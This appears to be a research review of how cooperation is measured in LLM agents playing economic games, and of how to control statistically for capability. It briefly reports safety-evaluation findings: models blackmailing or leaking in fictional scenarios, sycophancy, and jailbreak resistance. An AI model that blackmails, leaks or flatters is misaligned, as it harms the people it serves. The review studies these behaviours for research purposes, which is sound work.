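Affonso tested strategic depth with five games, and his description of one of them contains an error. In that game, two players each request between $11 and $20. If the requests total $20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, only the lower request is paid. The paper gives $15 as the equilibrium request. But two requests always total at least $22, so only the lower one is ever paid. A player can therefore beat a request of $15 by asking for $14, and this undercutting continues down to $11. Measuring distance from $15 would make a model that worked this out look less skilled than one that didn't.

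The cooperation games don't all measure the same thing. In one prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than they would get by always cooperating, so skilled partners could both gain by cooperating less.

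Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. Developers account for about 40% of the variation among the 25 published averages, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Developer and model size are also hard to separate. Four of Anthropic's six models were among the nine larger ones, compared with three of OpenAI's eight and two of Google's six. Claude Haiku cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o Mini.

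### Cooperation when nothing can follow

Models with similar average cooperation behaved very differently in the last round, when an opponent can no longer retaliate. The table shows cooperation rates for six of the larger models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
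| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |

Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games (57%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 68%), while Gemini 3 Pro did so in none of its 61. The difference is much too large to attribute to chance, although a single trial per combination isn't enough to tell whether a model would repeat its choice in the same game.

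Affonso interprets the Claude models' behavior as cooperation for its own sake, perhaps instilled by training, and the Gemini models' behavior as strategic. The Claude models might instead have failed to apply backward induction, but a selfish player doesn't need backward induction to defect in round 10. It only has to notice that this is the last round and that defection scores higher whatever the opponent does. Affonso's prompts stated both the current round and the total number of rounds.

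In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had models play ten-round games. When the models knew the length, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated throughout. Pal and colleagues call this constant cooperation a failure to exploit the opponent, which assumes that the models wanted to maximize their own points.

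The newer models tested by de Melo and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all used high reasoning settings, answered every comprehension question correctly and always cooperated in the harmony game, where cooperation is the dominant strategy. Their overall cooperation rates in the 20-round prisoner's dilemma were close, at 57%, 54% and 52%. But in the last round against generous partners, Claude cooperated in all 90 runs, GPT-5.2 in none and Gemini in 55.

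Misread payoffs are therefore an unlikely explanation, and GPT-5.2's defection isn't fully explained by a prediction that its partner would defect. When the partner had a cooperative reputation and showed cooperative expressions, GPT-5.2 estimated the partner's chance of cooperating in the last round at 0.88 on average, but still defected in all ten runs.

Claude's behavior doesn't fit a fixed concern for its partner's points either. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2. If the partner cooperates, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the player values the partner's points at more than two-thirds of its own. If the partner defects, the player gives up only 1 point and the partner gains 4, so valuing them at more than one quarter is enough. An agent with a fixed concern would so be more willing to cooperate with a defector. Claude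 did the opposite, cooperating with generous partners and generally defecting against exploitative ones in the last round.

Reciprocity explains this better and also fits Affonso's data. Opus 4.6's usual responses to cooperation and defection would produce a last-round rate of 57% if its opponents had cooperated in 59% of the ninth rounds. A model might reciprocate because it values fairness, or because it applies a rule like tit-for-tat without considering that the game is about to end. Some evidence from an older Claude model supports the second explanation. Pal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 responded to its partner's last move the same way whether the chance of the game ending after each round was 1% or 50%.

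Pal and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected in a game of unspecified length when told to maximize their own points. These models can therefore defect, even though they cooperate by default. But constant defection is a poor way to maximize points against a partner that reciprocates, so this result doesn't prove that they understood the game. If a model given the same instruction cooperated until a known last round and then defected, that would be better evidence that its usual last-round cooperation was a choice.

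*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026) analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that model families responded in opposite ways to identical instructions to be rational. Two equally skilled models could therefore differ in cooperation because they interpret such an instruction differently, rather than because one is more disposed to cooperate.

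### Can capability benchmarks predict cooperation?

Affonso argues that we cannot infer how cooperative a model is from capability benchmarks. Similar scores in coordination and strategic-depth games are only indirect evidence for this claim, because those games test a small part of what the benchmarks measure. A direct test would correlate benchmark scores with cooperation across models.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in teams where they lost nothing by helping each other. General capability correlated at only 0.16 with the share of the best possible performance that each team achieved. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of that maximum, while the more capable o3 reached 17%. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, which is consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. Team performance also depends on more than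 willingness to help. For example, the o3 teams had trouble completing tasks even though they responded to requests at a decent rate.

Affonso's results suggest capability might predict cooperation within a product family. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 39% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano 15%, and both belonged to the group of 16 models. Claude Opus also cooperated more than Claude Haiku, even after the adjustment for opponents. A benchmark could track these differences within families but fail to predict cooperation across developers if models with the same score were trained differently. The evidence so far supports the claim that models with similar capability can cooperate at very different rates, which is narrower than Affonso's claim.

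### Strategy and coding ability

Some studies ask models to write a complete strategy instead of choosing moves one by one. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four American models describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then translate their own descriptions into code. Differences between developers' models could therefore reflect programming skill as well as the strategies they devised, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges.

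His August follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (2026), removed this difference by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate every strategy into code. The paper compared models from four Chinese laboratories. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompt styles, and the strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, four with each attitude, in which more successful attitudes tended to spread until one took over. He ran each simulation 500 times.

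The table shows the results for the most direct prompt. A payoff ratio below 1 means that aggressive strategies earned less than cooperative ones. The last column shows the results when a second translator, DeepSeek V4, recoded about a tenth of the strategies.

| Model | Payoff ratio, aggressive to cooperative | Aggressive takeovers | Aggressive takeovers after partial recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
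| Qwen3-Max | 0.43 | 1% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.61 | 2% | 2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.70 | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 | 9% | 13% |

Four of the six differences between pairs of laboratories were statistically significant, and the order of the laboratories stayed the same after the recoding. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that each laboratory, rather than Chinese development as a whole, shapes its models' cooperative disposition. The average rate of aggressive takeovers was 5% for both the Chinese models and the four American ones, although the American figures came from the earlier translation method.

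Using one translator removes differences in the models' coding ability, but not in their skill at devising strategies. Aggressive strategies took over more often when they earned more relative to the cooperative ones. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated, so other strategies retaliated and left them with about 1 point a round. DeepSeek's sometimes cooperated and earned more. Qwen's low takeover rate may therefore mean that it was worse at writing profitable aggressive strategies, not that it was more inclined to cooperate.

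The neutral strategies, which are closer to a model's default behavior, hardly differed between models. With the direct prompt, all four models' neutral strategies cooperated fully with both cooperative and neutral opponents. This also explains why another of the study's results changed after the partial recoding. Cooperative takeovers were the most common outcome in six of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style before the recoding, and in nine after it. Every change was between cooperative and neutral strategies, which often earned nearly the same payoffs, so small differences in the code could determine which took over more often.

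## How can capability be controlled for statistically?

Few agents are equally skilled, so comparing only matched agents wastes most of the data. A *partial correlation* uses every agent. It predicts each game's score from capability with a straight line, subtracts the prediction and correlates what remains. If two games correlate with each other at *r*₁₂ and with capability at *r*₁c and *r*₂c, then

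partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁c*r*₂c) / √((1 − *r*₁c²)(1 − *r*₂c²)).

In the earlier ten-game example, the one-shot games correlate at 0.45 with each other and at −0.6 with skill. Suppose for now that capability is exactly the skill the games demand and that a researcher can measure it perfectly. The partial correlation is then (0.45 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.09/0.64 = 0.14, the correlation that would remain among agents of equal capability.

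The same calculation works when skill has opposite effects in the two games. In that example, a one-shot game and a repeated game correlate at −0.27. The partial correlation is (−0.27 + 0.36)/0.64, which is again 0.14, so controlling for capability reveals a disposition that the raw correlation hid.

### Noise in the measure of capability

In practice, a researcher has only a *capability proxy*, a measured stand-in such as a benchmark score. Its *reliability* is the share of its variation that reflects capability rather than noise. If the reliability is 0.7, a one-shot game that correlates −0.6 with capability correlates only −0.6 × √0.7 = −0.50 with the proxy. Controlling for the proxy then gives a partial correlation of (0.45 − 0.252)/(1 − 0.252) = 0.26, nearly double the correct value.

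The table adds agents with no cooperative disposition at all, whose scores depend only on skill and noise.

| Pair of games | Raw correlation | Perfect proxy | Proxy with reliability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-shot games | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Two one-shot games, no disposition | 0.36 | 0 | 0.14 |
| One-shot and repeated | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| One-shot and repeated, no disposition | −0.36 | 0 | −0.14 |

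A noisy proxy for capability can make agents that care about nobody look as if they share a cooperative disposition. In pairs of games of different types, it has the opposite effect and hides a real disposition. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing partial correlations. If these are much higher between games of the same type than between games of different types, the proxy has probably left some of capability's influence in the scores.

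Psychologists and epidemiologists have long known about this problem. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a statistically significant but spurious correlation 92% of the time.

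Collecting more data makes such false findings more common, because the leftover influence of temperature is more likely to reach statistical significance in a larger sample. In the example with no disposition, the spurious correlation of 0.14 would be significant in about 10% of studies with 25 models and in nearly all studies with 1,000. Studies of AI agents rarely include that many models, but they often record hundreds of thousands of decisions. An analysis that treated each decision as an independent observation would overstate the certainty of its results, as if the study had sampled a very large number of models.

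A researcher who knows the proxy's reliability can correct for it. When it is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values. In the one-shot example, an observed partial correlation of 0.26 implies a true value of 0.20 if the reliability is 0.8, 0.14 if it is 0.7, 0.05 if it is 0.6, and zero if it is 0.56. Researchers who report only the 0.26 can claim to have adjusted for a benchmark score, but not to have removed the influence of capability. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* describes how often authors confuse these two claims.

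### Which proxy?

A single benchmark is the simplest proxy. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another across chat models. If one underlying ability explains all of that correlation and affects each benchmark equally, 0.675 is also the reliability of a typical benchmark, so the 0.7 in the example is realistic. A benchmark that most current models have nearly solved would be less reliable, because their scores on it vary little.

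Model size is easy to control for when developers publish it, but this requirement generally limits a study to open models. Size also doesn't reflect improvements in training. On Ren and colleagues' capability scale, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 1.10, while Falcon with 40 billion scored 0.54 and Llama 2 with 7 billion scored −1.86. A researcher who controlled for size would treat the two Llama models as almost equally capable.

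Ratings based on people's votes, such as those from Chatbot Arena, cover many closed models. Voters choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer, so a rating may reflect a pleasant manner as well as competence. In *Safetywashing*, these ratings correlated at 0.62 with the capability scale.

That scale combines 12 benchmarks, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Ren and colleagues standardized the scores and computed their *first principal component*, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then computed rank correlations, which compare the order of the models, between this component and various safety benchmarks. The formula for combining equally good measures gives 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675 a joint reliability of about 0.96. Controlling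 for a measure that reliable would lower the partial correlation in the one-shot example to 0.16, close to the correct 0.14.

Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated at 0.82 with a test of ethical knowledge, but at −0.50 with ethical behavior in text adventures and at −0.67 with avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer. They were concerned about "safetywashing", in which developers present gains in capability as progress on safety. A strongly negative correlation is harmless in that respect, because making a model more capable won't raise its safety score. But a correlation of −0.67 is as much of a problem as one of 0.67 for separating disposition from skill, because the partial correlation formula uses the product of two correlations with capability.

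*Safetywashing* reports how strongly each benchmark relates to capability but does not adjust the benchmarks for it. It favors designing measures that depend less on capability instead. For instance, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its correct and incorrect answers, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy across language models. Dropping the part of the formula that rewards accuracy produced a measure that correlated at only 0.20.

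Later studies have applied the approach to other kinds of behavior. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviors, including honesty under pressure and accepting correction. The first principal component, which they called a general alignment factor, explained 60% of the variation in scores. For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the factor correlated with capability at 0.72. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variation in alignment.

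The unexplained remainder is an uncertain estimate of how much alignment differs between equally capable models. If the index had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for measurement error would raise the share explained by capability to 65%. With only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so capability could explain from 15% to 78% of the variance.

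Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated partial correlations. To measure capability, they averaged each model's scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher averages tended to do better at simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40.

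After the adjustment, refusing harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark still correlated at 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The strong correlation is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues warn that their composite covers knowledge but not planning or tool use. A similar gap would matter more in a study of games, where planning is part of the capability that needs to be controlled for.

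### Measuring the skill that games demand

A benchmark can be highly reliable and still be a poor control. When Wang and colleagues split the MMLU questions into random halves, models' scores on the two halves had a corrected correlation of 0.96. MMLU therefore measures something consistently, but it may not measure the ability to see that a partner can retaliate. How well the partial correlation controls for capability depends on the squared correlation between the benchmark score and the skill that affects play.

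A short, noisy test of strategic skill can be a better control than a noiseless general capability score, because it measures the skill that needs to be controlled for. In the one-shot example, controlling for a noiseless general score that correlates at only 0.7 with strategic skill leaves a partial correlation of 0.33, more than twice the correct 0.14. Controlling for a short test of strategic skill with a reliability of 0.8 leaves 0.23.

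Evidence is mixed on how much a general score would miss. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component's share of the variation in four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived. That comparison sets eight earlier models against only four later ones, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, but benchmarks that share content, such as mathematics, were still correlated after accounting for it. Games could likewise share a strategic skill that a general score only partly captures.

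The choice of capability scale can change the results even when two scales rank models in almost the same order. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), two scales had a rank correlation of 0.97 across 14 models, but switching between them changed 30% of the conclusions about how performance on individual metrics varied with capability. One scale placed the four strongest models close together and the other spread them out, which affects any method that fits a line.

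A game-specific test could ask an agent to calculate each player's payoff, identify a dominant option, predict the next move of a tit-for-tat player and find the choice that would earn a selfish player the most. It should not ask what the agent itself would do. Points won in a prisoner's dilemma would be a poor measure of skill, because a generous agent that understands the game perfectly would look unskilled. The questions also have to be hard enough that models' scores differ, unlike the comprehension questions in de Melo and colleagues' study, which the newer models all answered correctly.

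### Separate slopes for each game

A *latent-variable model* estimates capability from several tests instead of treating one score as the truth. Each test is an indicator of capability:

test score = *l* × capability + noise.

Game scores still follow the two-cause model, with loadings *a* on disposition and *b* on capability. The noise in each test can be estimated from the correlations between tests. If three tests all correlate with one another at 0.7, each has a loading, *l*, of √0.7 = 0.84 and a reliability of 0.7. The model accounts for this noise when it separates capability from disposition, so noise in a single test is no longer mistaken for disposition. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend this approach over ordinary regression. But it removes only what the tests have in common, so a researcher studying games should include tests of strategic skill.

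Every game also gets its own *b*, which can be positive or negative. *AI Cartography* (2026) models AI benchmarks with a separately estimated loading for each item, and the mathematics doesn't require the loadings to be positive. An ordinary regression can also give each game its own slope for capability. With one slope for all games, it could not represent capability raising cooperation in some games and lowering it in others.

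Suppose a researcher pools five one-shot games, where the slope of cooperation on capability is −0.6, with five repeated games, where it is +0.6. The common slope is zero, so the regression would remove none of capability's influence and leave every correlation unchanged. With eight one-shot games and two repeated ones, the common slope is −0.36, which is too shallow for the one-shot games and has the wrong sign for the repeated ones.

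| Pair of games | Raw correlation | After one common slope of −0.36 | After separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-shot games | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Two repeated games | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| One of each | −0.27 | −0.13 | 0.14 |

The adjustment raises the correlation between the repeated games because it increases skill's influence on them. This could easily happen in practice. For example, Kumar and colleagues used a single slope for six quite different games when they estimated how model size relates to cooperation.

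Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how to build such models for AI systems. He argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. In his model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce benchmark scores with some measurement error. Adjusting for complexity, this model fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor models did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws. Kearns modeled only capabilities, but a researcher could add games and a disposition factor.

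Such a model can separate disposition from capability only with an assumption that the data cannot test. If the two are correlated at *ρ*, each game's total relationship with capability is *b* + *ρa*, where *b* is the direct effect of capability and *a* is the effect of disposition. Researchers observe only this sum, so they cannot tell whether a game tracks capability because skill changes how agents play it or because more capable agents are also more cooperative. Assuming that *ρ* is zero separates the two effects, but without evidence. A better solution is to include a task so simple that skill should not affect the choice, making its *b* zero. Any relationship between that task and capability would then have to come through disposition.

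### The shortage of independent models

A study needs about 86 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is (2.80/0.31)² + 4, where 2.80 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection, and 0.31 is the Fisher z-transformation of 0.3. Detecting the partial correlation of 0.14 in the example would take about 400 models. A study of 25 models can reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.55 or more.

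These figures apply only if the proxy is perfect. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations of latent-variable models with a strong confounder, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 took about 80 observations with perfect measurement, 180 with a reliability of 0.8 and 1,200 with a reliability of 0.4. When the proxy is noisy, ordinary regression's estimate of the effect includes some of the confounder's influence, so it only appears to need fewer observations.

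Small samples of models can produce strong correlations by chance. Wang and colleagues found that models better at recognizing harmless behavior seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

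Related models make the shortage worse. Two versions from the same developer may share training data, methods and even weights, so the second adds less information than an unrelated model would. If a study has 40 models in families of five, and members of a family correlate at 0.6 on both of the adjusted scores, then by a standard approximation the variance of the estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.44 times what it would be with independent models. The 40 models therefore give about the same precision as 16 independent ones.

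Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreaks across 19 models. Treating the models as independent, they calculated that a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 tries. When they resampled whole developers instead, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation is probably positive, but its size is far less certain than the first calculation suggests.

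Linguists have a similar problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) splits each language's traits into a component shared by its family and a component of its own, then estimates correlations at both levels. The same split would work for AI developers. Researchers could test whether the models from one developer that cooperate more in one game also do so in another, and whether some developers produce more cooperative models across games. If disposition comes mostly from a developer's training methods, the second comparison matters more, but its sample may be only ten or so developers, however many models each has released.

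### Reasons not to control for capability

Controlling for capability can also remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. Suppose a developer trains a model to care about other players, and it learns to pay closer attention to their payoffs and moves as a result. This makes it more skilled, which helps it sustain cooperation in repeated games. If a one-unit increase in disposition raises cooperation by 0.3 directly and skill by 0.5, and each unit of skill raises cooperation by 0.6, the total effect of disposition is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, but controlling for skill leaves only the direct 0.3.

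Researchers cannot tell from a partial correlation whether cooperative disposition affects skill. The same scores could result if disposition had no effect on skill but developers that train more cooperative models also happened to train more skilled ones, in which case controlling for skill would be right. Distinguishing the two cases takes an experiment that changes either disposition or skill, such as training copies of a model to be more cooperative and testing whether their skill improves.

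Controlling for the wrong variable can even create bias. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* makes this point about research on how well people judge their own performance, where investigators routinely adjust for the performance itself. Controlling for chatbot ratings could cause the same problem in studies of AI agents. Suppose skill and cooperative disposition are unrelated, but each correlates at 0.6 with a model's rating. Among models with the same rating, the more cooperative ones would then tend to be less skilled, with a partial correlation of −0.56 between the two traits. The rating would also be a poor control, reducing the correlation between the two one-shot games only from 0.45 to 0.43. Each game correlates at only −0.18 with the rating, because skill lowers cooperation in those games while disposition raises it, offsetting half of skill's contribution.

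Another objection to controlling for capability is that it can be part of what cooperation means. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) defines *cooperative intelligence* as an agent's ability to achieve its goals through mutual gains with a wide range of partners in a wide range of settings. Under this definition, controlling for skill would remove part of what the measure is meant to capture.

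A contest held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 scored 25 teams' agents in simulated situations such as haggling over fruit, organizing a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Agents did well by bringing about mutual cooperation, although some scenarios included uncooperative partners to test whether agents could avoid exploitation. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent would score poorly if it wanted to cooperate but couldn't persuade anyone, or if it could persuade its partners but preferred to exploit them.

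Smith and colleagues controlled for one kind of capability by having every agent run on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, so no team could win by paying for a better model. Agents could still differ in strategic skill, because the added code could store memories, perform calculations and organize the agent's reasoning.

Before the contest, the organizers labeled each situation with the abilities they expected it to require, such as negotiation and persuasion. They then estimated each agent's abilities from the situations in which it did well. The best agents differed from a baseline agent designed to act rationally mainly in persuasion. But these estimates don't separate ability from willingness, because an agent that can persuade others but doesn't try would receive the same low estimate as one that tries and fails.

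*Position* (2025), a paper arguing for tests designed specifically for AI, distinguishes a trait that causes its indicators from a composite that researchers build out of them. Cooperative intelligence could be a composite of skill and willingness, as a decathlon score combines running and throwing, rather than a trait with a single underlying cause. A composite score would be meaningful even if skill and willingness were unrelated, but it couldn't show that an agent has a cooperative disposition.

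The right adjustment therefore depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Suitable estimate |
|---|---|
| Which agent will achieve the best joint results in settings like the test? | The unadjusted score |
| Does a cooperation score help predict behavior beyond what a benchmark already predicts? | A partial correlation or regression that includes that benchmark |
| Do equally skilled agents differ in how willing they are to cooperate? | A latent-variable model with tests of strategic skill and separate slopes for each game |
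| What would training an agent to be more cooperative do overall? | An experiment that changes the training, without adjusting for any skill that results |

A company choosing an agent to negotiate with its suppliers can reasonably use the unadjusted score, as long as the test resembles the job. If it only wants to know whether adding a cooperation score improves its predictions, it doesn't need to correct for noise in a benchmark, because it will use the same noisy benchmark to make those predictions. Someone worried that a more skilled successor will stop cooperating needs the third estimate, which requires the most models and the strongest assumptions.

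## Do cooperation scores predict teamwork once capability is controlled for?

If cooperation in games reflects more than skill, it might help predict how well agents work together even after adjusting for capability. Kumar and colleagues tested this with the 41 open models and six games described earlier. They also had copies of each model work in teams to analyze data and write scientific reports. Behavior in the games predicted how good the reports were, and the researchers concluded that cooperative disposition is "not reducible to general ability". They propose the games as a cheap way to screen models before deploying them in teams.

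The coefficients below come from the study's first version, published in April 2026, which covered 35 models. The October version added six newer models, more runs and another capability benchmark.

### Greedy in one game, generous in the next

The first experiment measured how far each model's play was from the group's optimum, on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. The table shows how several factors changed that distance. Negative numbers mean play closer to the optimum.

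| Factor | Change in distance |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | −0.051 |
| Thinking variant, which reasons at length before answering | +0.029 |
| Theory-of-mind prompt, which asks the model to consider what others think | −0.038 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | 0.000 |

These effects are small compared with the regression's unexplained variation, which had a standard deviation of 0.23. The raw behavior of particular models is more informative, so the next table compares three small models (Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) with three larger ones (Phi-4, OLMo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). All choices can range from 0 to 10.

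| Choice | Small models | Larger models | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens taken from the shared resource | 9.5–10 | 4.1–5.3 | 0 |
| Effort in the weakest-link game | 9.9–10 | 6.1–9.5 | 10 |
| Tokens given per round in the collective-risk game | 8.7–9.8 | 1.0–2.1 | About 1 |

In all three games, the small models chose close to the largest number allowed, which looks greedy in the first game and public-spirited in the second. Their giving in the collective-risk game was wasteful rather than generous. Ten players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds, so players who give 9 tokens each reach the target in the second round. Anything they give after that benefits nobody, and the prompt included the running total every round.

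Larger models can have fixed habits too. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five commercial models in a similar game and varied the chance that missing the target would wipe out everyone's savings. Four models gave roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four gave even at zero risk, where contributing costs the player money and can't help the group. Several models correctly identified the higher-paying strategy at a given risk when asked separately, yet they hardly changed what they gave. Most models did give less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered. Kumar and colleagues tested only a 50% risk, so their collective-risk measure cannot distinguish a habit of giving an equal share from a response to the danger.

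### From games to scientific reports

In the second experiment, copies of one model formed four teams that worked in sequence. The first team described a dataset, the second built a statistical model of it, the third evaluated that model and the fourth wrote the report. Each team had two or three agents, and all four teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10. GPT-5.4 Mini judged each report's accuracy, quality and completeness, and the analysis puts each of these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

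The analysis has two levels, which the researchers fitted together. The first treats a model's average behavior in a game as a noisy measurement of its true tendency, θ:

observed average = θ + sampling error.

The likely size of the error depends on how much the model's behavior varied from run to run and on how many runs there were. The second level predicts the report scores:

report score = α + β₁θ₁ + … + β₆θ₆ + γ × conditions + δ × capability + noise.

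The conditions include the task, the budget and team size. The capability controls in the April version were model size, whether the model was a thinking variant, and scores on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check. The October version added scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

The table gives the coefficients (β) from April, based on 34 models. The analysis leaves out one model because it could not reliably produce valid answers in the punishment game. Each coefficient is the change in a report score when a model's game measure is one standard deviation higher. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

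| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (effort) | +0.048* | +0.091* | +0.150* |
| Collective risk (contribution) | 0.000 | +0.012* | −0.004 |
| Team production (withdrawal) | −0.008* | −0.146* | −0.216* |
| Shared resource (extraction) | −0.022 | +0.827* | +0.748* |
| Shared resource with punishment (extraction) | −0.006 | −0.632* | −0.578* |
| Public goods | −0.041* | +0.321* | +0.001 |

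Weakest-link effort is the only measure that predicts better reports on all three outcomes. The other results are hard to reconcile with a general cooperative disposition. Models that took more from the shared resource, which is the selfish choice, wrote better and more complete reports. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these models produce more output at each stage. The public goods measure predicts lower accuracy but higher quality, so whatever it measures can't improve reports in general. The collective-risk and shared-resource coefficients also change sign between outcomes, although the negative ones could be due to chance.

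The team-production result is ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues interpret low withdrawals as conserving resources, but the project fails if players withdraw too little. Withdrawing less helps the group only when a model would otherwise withdraw more than the optimal 6 tokens.

The two largest coefficients for quality belong to the two versions of the shared-resource game. If *x* is a model's extraction without punishment and *y* its extraction with punishment, both in standard units, their joint contribution is

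0.827*x* − 0.632*y* = 0.195*x* + 0.632(*x* − *y*).

Most of the effect comes from the difference between *x* and *y*. The models with the best reports took a lot when nobody could punish them and relatively little when somebody could. Kumar and colleagues also read this as sensitivity to punishment. A selfish agent that anticipates punishment would behave this way too, so the strongest pattern in the table looks more like strategic skill than concern for others.

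### Thousands of rows, 41 models

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that capability could drive both game behavior and report quality, and they call their result a "predictive association" instead of a causal effect. Even the association is less certain than the intervals suggest.

A model's game measures are the same in every one of its rows of data, so they can explain only differences between models. The October analysis has 3,473 rows, about 85 per model. Models also differ in ways that neither the games nor the benchmarks capture, such as how reliably they use software tools, and such a difference affects all of a model's reports. Analysts usually allow for this with a *random intercept*, a separate error term for each model. The equation for the report scores has no such term, so it treats 85 results from one model much as if they came from 85 different models.

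If only a tenth of the unexplained variation in report scores were between models, and every model had the same number of rows, the intervals would be about three times too narrow. A game measure with no real relation to the reports would then have roughly a 52% chance of being marked with an asterisk as statistically significant, instead of 5%.

The April data have 43 rows per model, so under the same assumption their intervals should be about 2.3 times wider. If the coefficients themselves stayed the same, the interval for the weakest-link coefficient would still exclude zero for accuracy and quality, but not for completeness. Some of the study's findings might therefore hold after a correction.

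Cooperation scores might not predict teamwork once capability is controlled for, because of how the two levels of the analysis interact. When a model's reports are better than its benchmarks predict, the analysis has no random intercept to account for the difference, but it can adjust the model's estimated game tendencies instead. With a coefficient of 0.827, raising a tendency θ by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.08 to predicted quality, which is close to the noise standard deviation of 0.10 in that equation. Sampling errors in the game averages were as large as 0.35, which leaves plenty of room for such adjustments in some models. Kumar and colleagues count it as an advantage that the reports help to estimate the game tendencies, but without a random intercept, the reports may be shaping the measures that the study uses to predict them.

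The rows are also spread unevenly across models. In October, conditions per model ranged from 6 to 179, and the strongest models had some of the fewest. The six models that scored above 80% on MMLU-Pro had 99 conditions in total, while Gemma 3 1B alone had 145. With no random intercept, models with more rows have more influence on the coefficients, so the results mostly describe the weaker models.

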